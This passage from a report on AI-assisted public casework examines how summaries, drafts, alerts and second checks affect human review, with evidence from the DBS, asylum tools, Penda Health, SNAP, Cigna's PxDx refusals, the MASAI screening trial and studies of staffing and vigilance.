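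A score alone gives a team little to discuss. Caseworkers could only guess whether a 15 reflected last year's investigation or a benefits record from a decade ago. The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed, from under 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score. A designer could leave out the middling scores, which the teams ignored, and show the extreme ones with the records behind them.

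Scores can have more influence than they did in Douglas County, where the team received the score after the discussion and didn't have to do anything in response. In Albright's bail study, recommendations apparently changed what judges risked by being lenient.

### Summaries that leave something out

An AI summary can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Suppose the woman whose sister lent her money sends in a letter explaining the loan, which is filed on page 31 of her records. The summary correctly reports her wages, the deposit and the income limit, but omits the letter. A caseworker who relies on the summary will refuse the claim.

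Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) now uses an AI tool to summarise much more serious cases. DBS decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, and it describes many of these decisions as very difficult and finely balanced. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, drew attention to the tool after finding its entry in the government's register of algorithms, published in October 2026. For every referral made through the online portal, the tool reads the evidence and produces a summary with references to the original documents. The summary is ready when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each.

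The government's record emphasises that caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. It lists omissions and over-reliance among the risks. To prevent over-reliance, the DBS plans training, guidance, mandatory reading of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks. To prevent inaccuracies, it relies on the references, sampling by reviewers, and automated checks that each statement follows from the evidence the model retrieved.

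Illingworth points out a gap in the automated checks. One model searches the documents for relevant passages, another summarizes those passages, and the checks compare the summary with them. If the search misses a page, the summary can still match the passages that were found and pass the checks. The references don't reveal the omission either, because a caseworker can only click to verify statements that appear in the summary.

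Before barring anyone, the DBS sends the person the information it is relying on and allows eight weeks for a reply, which is a further safeguard when an omission makes someone look dangerous. But if an omission makes someone look harmless, the case may end at the first stage without anyone else reading the file. Illingworth describes how the tool could fail and doesn't document an actual failure. Still, the DBS has published no accuracy figure, and before launch it had tested the tool on made-up data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases.

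The Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of about a third. A sample of their decisions was of similar quality. But specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot provides little evidence of what happens when a decision-maker receives a faulty one. Nobody outside the service knows the DBS tool's fault rate, but if it were also 9 per cent, about 108 of its 1,200 monthly summaries would be faulty.

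The asylum tool went into operation in April 2026. The minister, Norris, told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. They may still save time, because staff in the pilot used the summaries to refresh their memory of a case. But those staff may also have read less of the evidence. The pilot tested for over-reliance by asking them. None thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what they have overlooked.

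Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the safeguards against inaccurate information entering asylum decisions. According to a passage reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the tools may filter out crucial information, and asylum seekers don't see the output. Showing it to them would be an easy check, because the person who was interviewed is more likely than anyone to notice that the summary leaves out an arrest or a threat.

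Workers may not use a summary in the way its designers intended. Jørring (2025), in *Automatically Prepared?*, observed Danish job centres for more than 80 hours and interviewed 25 people about automatically generated profiles of clients. Some workers used the profiles to simplify their preparation, while others prepared more elaborately. Still others prepared very little and looked things up during the meeting. That may work well for someone who knows the systems and can ask the client questions in person, but a DBS caseworker reading a referral has no such conversation.

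An agency can test for omissions if it knows which fact decided each of its old cases. The benefits office has 240 cards recording this. If the deciding fact was in the file in 150 of those cases, the office can summarise those files and count how many summaries include that fact. If all of them do, the omission rate for similar files is probably below 2 per cent. The office should also list every document in the file beside the summary and mark those the summary doesn't draw on, so that the caseworker knows where to look. For refusals, the office could hold back the summary until the caseworker has read the file.

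### Drafted decisions and suggested replies

A draft combines a recommendation with selected facts, and it reads like finished work. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

Drafts have worked better in tutoring. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested *Tutor CoPilot*, which suggests replies to tutors during online maths lessons. The tutor presses a button to get suggestions, then chooses one, edits it or asks for another. The trial included 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils, and the researchers chose at random which tutors got access. Pupils whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils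 of the lowest-rated tutors. In their lesson messages, tutors with access asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which may explain the gains. Tutors complained that some suggestions were wrong for the pupil's age. Mastery was measured by a short test at the end of each lesson, so the main result concerns immediate learning.

In a later British trial by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi (2025), the AI drafted messages to pupils and a human tutor approved them before they were sent. The tutors sent about three-quarters with little or no change. Pupils in this group were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem on the next topic than pupils taught by tutors alone. The trial was small, with 165 pupils, but it suggests that a person who approves most drafts isn't necessarily failing to check them, since the drafts may be good.

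AI drafts are safer where the worker can see an error in the draft itself. A tutor can judge a hint about fractions by reading it, and the pupil's next answer quickly shows whether it helped. Reading a refusal letter isn't enough for a caseworker to judge it, because the mistake may be in a document that isn't mentioned in the letter. For the benefits office, it would be better to have the caseworker record the decision and the main reason before the AI writes the letter. This saves most of the typing and leaves the judgment with the caseworker.

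### A second check at clinics in Nairobi

The most closely studied second check is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. They examine the patient and type their notes, while OpenAI's GPT-4o model reviews the notes in the background. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red alert. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

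An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda then made the review automatic and had to decide when to run it. The designers first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They settled on checking each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved to the next. A second check therefore works best in the short interval between a worker forming a view and telling anyone about it.

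*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

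A randomised trial of the same tool, published in 2026, was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was also consistent with no effect. The researchers concluded that the tool was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. The tool cost about four US cents per patient and made no noticeable difference to the length of a visit.

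The trial's reviewers also rated the notes, and again preferred those written with the tool, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients may have done no better because nearly all of them recovered anyway, which left few failures to prevent. The tool may also have mainly improved the notes, since notes are what it checks. That would fit the earlier study, where the largest improvement was a 32 per cent reduction in history-taking errors, and the trial's finding of no difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure.

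An agency evaluating a second check should therefore use evidence from outside its own paperwork. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a suitable comparison for two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after AI feedback. Doctors at the clinic examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was the original, and laboratory tests provided more evidence. The benefits office could similarly save each decision before and after the check and ask a reviewer who has phoned the claimant to compare them.

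Averages can also hide a few important cases. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her notice a child's heart condition, which a specialist then confirmed. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home. But the tool reads only what clinicians type, so it can help only if someone has examined the child and recorded the findings.

### Where to set the alert threshold

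A second check has to find mistakes without interrupting so often that workers stop reading the alerts. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, H the harm avoided by correcting it and c the cost of interrupting the worker. An alert is worth sending when

p × H > c.

If a wrongful refusal takes ten hours to put right and an alert takes six minutes to deal with, an alert saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 1 per cent. But this calculation leaves out the effect of each false alert on how carefully the worker reads the next one. This effect can be large. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computerised drug safety warnings.

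The table uses invented figures for the benefits office, where 36 of the 360 weekly decisions are wrong. It assumes that caseworkers correct every error they properly examine.

| Threshold for an alert | Alerts | Real errors among them | Share of alerts examined properly | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 16 | 90% | 14 |
| Middle | 60 | 28 | 70% | 20 |
| Low | 180 | 34 | 30% | 10 |

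The low threshold detects the most errors but results in the fewest being corrected. It would look like the best choice if a vendor reported only the number of errors detected.

Penda's designers found a workable threshold by trying the tool with clinicians. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always triggered a red alert, because a diagnosis is unreliable without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' note-taking too drastically, so Penda relaxed the rule. During testing, Penda also fixed a fault that made closing one red alert set off another.

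Clinicians don't always act on good alerts. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues considered 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. An agency that guards only against workers following AI blindly may therefore overlook workers ignoring good advice. Red alerts were also very common at Penda. In the earlier study, 45 per cent of visits initially triggered one, falling to 35 per cent as clinicians learned to avoid them.

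### Deciding first, pausing and reading explanations

Asking workers to decide before they see advice protects them from bad advice, but it can also make them resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The Douglas County teams, who discussed each case before opening the score, were similarly reluctant to change their minds once they saw it.

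The form of the advice may matter more than the order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases in one of three ways. Average scores were 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources, 85 per cent with AI advice first, and 82 per cent with AI advice after clinicians gave their own answer. The two AI groups did not differ significantly. The AI set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and commented on the differences. A clinician could discover an overlooked symptom from those comments, but not from a score of 15 on a 20-point scale. When workers decide first, the advice that follows should name the fact or rule that counts against their decision.

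Designers can also make people pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to reveal it. With these methods, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. The designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings, and the methods mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

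A pause reduces goodwill and also takes time. Two extra minutes on each of the 360 claims would take 12 of the office's 300 weekly hours. The office should require a provisional decision only for refusals, debts and unusual files, where errors do the most harm. If caseworkers had to type a reason for every claim, they would probably soon paste the same sentence into each one.

Explanations often help less than hoped, even though they seem like an easier remedy. In *‘Just like I thought’*, they had no effect on the police officers' trust. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), they made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in maze experiments that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. A caseworker can check "The letter on page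 31 describes this deposit as a loan" in a few seconds, whereas "high risk because of financial history" is almost impossible to check.

### When a worker makes a better system worse

A serious objection to designing better advice is that if the system is more accurate than the worker, letting the worker decide may only add mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. People working with AI had significantly better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

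People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one study of detecting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

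More recent studies with language models also support the objection. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored well above both. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI asked doctors to improve AI answers to health questions. They could improve answers from September 2024 models but, on average, not those from April 2025 models, and today's models are stronger still.

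Accurate systems are hard for workers to improve on, by the same arithmetic used earlier for scripts. Suppose a worker corrects half of a system's errors. If the system is right in 80 per cent of cases, the worker improves the results as long as he changes fewer than 12.5 per cent of its correct answers. If it is right in 95 per cent, he must change fewer than 2.6 per cent. A worker who improved last year's results can therefore make results worse when the system becomes more accurate, even if he is as skilled as before.

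But most of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same information. Doctors reading a written case couldn't examine the patient, and participants judging a hotel review couldn't phone the hotel. A caseworker can phone the claimant and learn things the AI doesn't have. An AI that interviewed claimants itself would reduce this advantage, but would not remove it where someone has to visit a home or examine a child.

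So the objection is strong for decisions that depend entirely on the file. If the system is clearly more accurate on these, the agency shouldn't ask a worker to redo the system's reasoning out of habit. It can close the case automatically if the conditions for that are met. If they aren't, because the decision is a refusal or can't be reversed, the agency should ask the worker to check specific things the system can't know, such as whether the claimant understood the question. People seem to make decisions worse mostly when they are asked only whether they agree with the system.

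### Choosing a form of help

When and how AI help should reach the worker depends on the stakes, on whether the worker or the system is more accurate, and on how much time the worker has. The agency should compare their accuracy on its own reviewed cases and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. It should assume a worker has enough time only if he can open the original file and make a phone call, since a busy worker may treat any form of help as the decision. It should also consider whether workers who rely on the help will keep the skill to work without it.

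In the table, low stakes means that an error is small and easy to reverse.

| Stakes | Who is more accurate | Time to check | Form of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | System | Little | Close favourable cases automatically and check a sample. Use recommendations for the rest |
| Low | System | Enough | Recommendation with links to the evidence. The worker looks for facts missing from the file |
| Low | Worker | Little | No score. Drafted letters after the worker has decided, and alerts only for likely errors |
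| Low | Worker | Enough | Summary with links to the original documents, or suggestions when the worker asks |
| High | System | Little | Don't rely on the worker as a safeguard. Free up time first, and send disagreements to a second person |
| High | System | Enough | The worker investigates and decides first, then sees the system's answer and reasons. A second person settles disagreements |
| High | Worker | Little | Second check for the most harmful errors only. No summary in place of the file |
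| High | Worker | Enough | The worker decides from the original file, then gets a second check that names the fact or rule in doubt |

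## Setting caseloads so that workers have time to check

Agencies often adopt AI because their workers have too little time for their cases. The same shortage makes the AI's work hard to check, because checking also takes time. Whether workers check it properly depends on how many hours the AI frees and how the agency uses them.

### How much time AI frees, and where it goes

The best measurements come from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Compared with their colleagues, adopters cut their time in the records system by 13.4 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation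 Burden* reports that scribes saved about 73 seconds of note-writing per patient, or 28 per cent, in one emergency department.

Users may overestimate how much time an AI tool saves them. In a pilot reported in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the records system logged an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most of the doctors reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The two figures don't cover quite the same doctors or tasks, but an agency that sets caseloads from a survey of pilot users may be counting on time that workers don't have.

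AI can also save a lot of time on one task without making the whole job much shorter. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that AI scribes cut note-writing from 36 to 11 per cent of visit time in simulated consultations. Visits did not become significantly shorter, and clinicians had to spend some time reviewing and correcting the AI's notes.

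Some of the time that AI scribes save goes to extra patients. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that adopters in Rotenstein's study saw about half a patient more each week. A clinician with 32 hours of appointments a week would save about 54 minutes, and half of a 20-minute visit would take only 10 of those minutes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* found an increase of 0.8 visits a week, along with more billing per visit. Clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that a scribe hadn't made it easier to see more patients, and some valued it for capturing the wording that insurers require.

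Doctors also saved some time outside working hours. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, after-hours note-writing fell among 263 clinicians, and the share with burnout dropped from 52 to 39 per cent after 30 days. The pilot that logged 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout. Less evening paperwork is good for workers, but it doesn't give them more time to check, so an agency that wants them to check has to schedule time for it.

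### Checking 600 drafts with four workers or two

Suppose the benefits office has AI draft all 600 of its weekly decisions, and caseworkers only check them. A careful check takes 12 minutes, so checking every draft takes 120 of the office's 300 weekly hours. With the other 180 hours, the office could hold 360 half-hour conversations with claimants whose cases are unusual. It could instead check 900 more drafts a week, or do without six of its 10 caseworkers.

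The budget usually determines which of these happens. If the business case for the system relied on lower salary costs, the office has committed the 180 hours to those savings before anyone checks a draft. Even if every caseworker stays, the hours may go to new claims, since demand for a free service tends to grow with supply, as Lipsky observed.

A further cut would take away hours needed for checking. Suppose 5 per cent of the drafts, or 30 a week, are wrong. A careful check catches 80 per cent of errors, while a two-minute glance catches 20 per cent. With four caseworkers, the office can check every draft carefully. With two, it has 60 hours, enough for 240 careful checks (48 hours) and 360 glances (12 hours).

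| Arrangement | Hours | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check of all 600 | 120 | 24 | 6 |
| 240 careful checks and 360 glances, chosen at random | 60 | 13 | 17 |
| 240 careful checks and 360 glances, chosen by a risk flag | 60 | 17 | 13 |
| Glance at all 600 | 20 | 6 | 24 |

In the second row, the 240 carefully checked drafts contain 12 of the 30 errors. Caseworkers catch 9.6 of those, plus 3.6 of the 18 errors in the other drafts. In the third row, a flag for risky cases puts 18 of the 30 errors in the carefully checked group, so caseworkers catch 14.4 there and 2.4 elsewhere. The flag recovers about a third of the catches the office lost by halving the hours. Every row has 600 completed decisions, so a manager who counts only those would miss the difference in errors caught.

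To judge whether such a saving is worthwhile, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests dividing the hours saved by the number of extra errors let through. The saving disappears if each error creates more work than that. Going from four caseworkers to two saves 60 hours a week and lets through 10.8 more errors, so the break-even point is about five and a half hours per error. If a wrong decision takes ten hours to put right, the extra errors create 108 hours of work, or 72 with the risk flag, which is still more than the office saves. Much of that work falls on appeals staff and claimants, so it won't appear in the office's own budget.

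All the rates in this example are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. A careful check may catch much less than 80 per cent of errors. The doctors who missed most of the planted errors in Biro's study came closer to the rate for a glance, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A glance may catch nothing if the mistake is a missing document. In that case the office should check 300 drafts carefully and leave the rest unchecked, which would catch 12 errors instead of 9.6. The office can find its own rates by planting known errors among the drafts.

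The accuracy of the AI matters as much as the quality of the checking. If only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, the office could stop checking and let through six errors a week, the same number that now get past a careful check of every draft. In Lijo's model, checking is not worthwhile below a certain error rate, which depends on how long an error takes to find and how much harm it does. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to put right later, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. But to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, the office would need to check 352 similar drafts and find no errors.

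Above the threshold, the model implies that a worker who checks exactly as much as the stakes justify will let errors through at the same rate however good the AI is, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. The public gets faster decisions but not more accurate ones until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Workers who overestimate the AI let more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking drafts that each contained nine figures. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of drafts, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how far people would behave the same way.

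### Spending scarce hours where errors are likely

American states face a real version of the benefits office's problem. From October 2027, a state must pay part of the cost of its SNAP food benefits if its payment errors amount to 6 per cent or more of those benefits. One remedy is to have experienced staff check decisions before any money goes out. In one state, these staff spent under five minutes per case checking income alone, and broader checks would have taken about seven and a half minutes.

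*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of directing these checks. A risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error but doesn't show where in the case the error might be. An AI flag identifies a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the third method, reviewers check flags in order of risk score, then search the unflagged cases. The simulation assumed that searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and fixes its errors half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80 per cent of the time.

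Of the 27 states (counting the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6 per cent, the combined method brought 26 below that level, the risk score alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the risk score and the combined method succeeded, the score alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time. AI flags fell short because an AI reading the file can't detect income from a job the claimant never mentioned. A reviewer who follows only the flags won't find it either, so an agency using flags should set aside some hours for searching files without them.

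These results depend on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on real files, though the combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied them. The reviews also generally cost much less than even the lowest penalty. Because the new law penalizes states for errors, they have a reason to pay for checking, and the benefits office does not. But the simulation used records of households that were receiving benefits, so it can't show how many people a state wrongly refused.

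### Doctors who signed 300,000 refusals

Laws in many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used software called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of treatments Cigna accepted for it. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

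At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At 12 minutes each, they would have taken 60,000 hours, or about 170 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that checking each refusal would have meant hiring many more doctors. Before the software, processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims. Most of the saving therefore came from removing the review that was supposed to protect patients. Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, which told the reporters that its decisions comply with the law.

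One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient had a deficiency. Cigna paid only after he took the case to an outside reviewer. He was a doctor and unusually persistent. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal such refusals, so it could not have learned much from appeals about how many of the refusals were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, with no AI, that covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process pays the vast majority of claims automatically and the refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It also said that the refusals come after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. If so,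 the refusals did less harm than their number suggests. But Cigna gave no figure for how long its doctors spend on each one, and a doctor who spends about a second can't tell whether a refusal is wrong.

Cigna also gave the doctors reason to hurry by sending them monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Debby Day, another Cigna doctor, later told ProPublica that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. An agency that wants real checks shouldn't rank workers by how quickly they clear drafts. It should look into unusually fast approvals, because the time a worker spends on each draft is the easiest sign of review in name only to measure.

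### Why people miss rare errors

Even with enough time, people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched for targets such as letters, weapons in luggage or signs of disease in scans. In such experiments, the share of targets missed can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets are rarer. Searchers can still tell a target from a harmless object, but they more readily conclude that nothing is there. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

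In most of the experiments with rare targets, 2 to 5 per cent of images contained a target, which is close to the error rate in the benefits office. But finding a weapon in an X-ray is different from finding a misread rule in a claimant's file, so the figures may not carry over. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that the published effects are somewhat too large.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses to lost attention. Caruso and colleagues emphasise expectation, and found that the effect was stronger when people were told after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A caseworker who approves draft after draft and hears of no problems may also come to expect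 none. In a related experiment, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people using a more accurate detection system did better overall but became more likely to accept its false detections.

Telling people to be careful is unlikely to solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that failed to remove the effect in earlier experiments, including forced delays, filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Mixing in extra targets helped, which is one reason to plant known errors in a caseworker's queue.

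Adding reviewers can fail too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51 per cent of them, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. A majority vote fails whenever most reviewers miss the error. So when an office has two people check the same draft, one objection should be enough reason to look again.

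If caseworkers' careful checks in the benefits office caught 60 per cent of errors instead of 80, they would catch 18 errors a week instead of 24, even using the full 120 hours. How the office divides the work can also affect vigilance. Caseworkers who spend all week approving drafts see mostly correct ones, whereas those who also decide some claims themselves have a reason to keep reading closely.

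### The Swedish trial that halved the reading and found more cancers

Workers can sometimes check less without missing more errors. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which AI scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read the about 7 per cent that scored 10.

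*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of readings fell by 44 per cent with AI support, from 109,692 to 61,248. Even so, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

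A stricter test was how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other, or 82 cancers against 93, according to Lund University. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not prove that AI support reduced interval cancers, but it does rule out, with reasonable confidence, that the new arrangement was more than 20 per cent worse.

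The trial removed about half of the human work but kept several safeguards. At least one radiologist read every scan, however low its score. The AI could also circle suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to keep these marks hidden until they had read the scan themselves. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, and they did this about as often as before. When the software failed, the scan got the usual two readings.

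The radiologists also kept real authority over the result. Their instructions were to recall women with the very highest scores for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 39 per cent of these women, which kept false alarms down.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted them to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on the others. This makes good use of the effect of expectation, provided the score is accurate. If it were badly wrong, radiologists would be least suspicious of the scans where the score had missed a cancer.

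A benefits office can't copy the saving directly. MASAI's saving came mostly from removing a second reader, but the benefits office has only one person checking each draft. Halving the hours would leave time for only a glance at 360 drafts. A caseworker may also have to phone someone to check a draft, whereas a scan contains most of what a radiologist needs to judge it. Nearly all the radiologists in the trial had more than five years' experience reading scans, so it didn't test how well newcomers would do.

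AI may also free less than 44 per cent of radiologists' time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend only 9 per cent of their working time reading screening scans. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free 4.5 per cent of their time. If the share of women called back for tests rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved. In MASAI that share rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

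### Working out the caseload before the budget

An agency should measure how long a careful check takes before it decides how many workers it needs. It can time experienced workers on real drafts, including the time they spend opening original documents and making phone calls. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, a caseworker with 30 hours a week for checking can check 150 drafts a week. Assigning 300 would leave six minutes for each, even if the job description requires careful review.

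If the agency can't afford enough workers, it should reduce the number of drafts that need a careful check. If the benefits office goes back to granting its 240 routine claims automatically, it needs six hours a week to check a sample of them and 72 hours to check the other 360 carefully. That adds up to 78 hours, or just under three caseworkers, compared with four for checking every claim. This is better than having two caseworkers glance at most of the drafts, because the office chooses which decisions go out unchecked, and a mistake in one of those favours the claimant.

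But some of the 360 remaining claims will need a phone call. If a quarter of them need an extra 20 minutes, that adds 30 hours a week, or one more caseworker. The office should budget for those hours along with the software, and review them whenever claim numbers change. If claims rise but the budget doesn't, the office should let waiting times grow or ask for more staff before it shortens the checks, because claimants and managers will notice a longer queue but not a shorter check.

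## Helping workers learn and keep the skill to judge

Caseworkers gain little from having time to check a decision if they can't tell when it is wrong. New caseworkers may never learn to tell because the system does the judging from their first day, and experienced ones may lose the skill because they no longer use it often enough. These two kinds of deskilling need different remedies. Beginners need help that teaches them to judge and is then withdrawn, while experts need enough practice to keep their skill.

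Good results while workers have help don't show that the workers are learning. Bridge's scripts produced large gains for pupils with new teachers, and Tutor CoPilot helped the pupils of the weakest tutors most, but researchers measured both results while the help was still in place. Without it, the teachers and tutors might have done no better than before.

### Four new teachers and their reading programmes

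*Curriculum Materials for Elementary Reading* (Valencia, Place and colleagues, 2006) followed four American teachers from the last year of their training through their first three years of work. The researchers observed each teacher at least 17 times and interviewed each at least 32 times. All four had taken the same training course, and their supervisors considered them capable, but their schools gave them very different materials for teaching reading.

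Stephanie taught second grade in a school where only 39 per cent of pupils read at the expected level. She had to spend all 90 minutes of daily reading time on tightly structured programmes, keep pace with her colleagues and give the same weekly tests. Hannah, at a small private school, had to use a textbook series with a detailed teacher's guide, but could choose among its lessons. Charles's district gave him a binder of goals and teaching strategies and left him to plan the lessons. Dorothy could teach however she liked.

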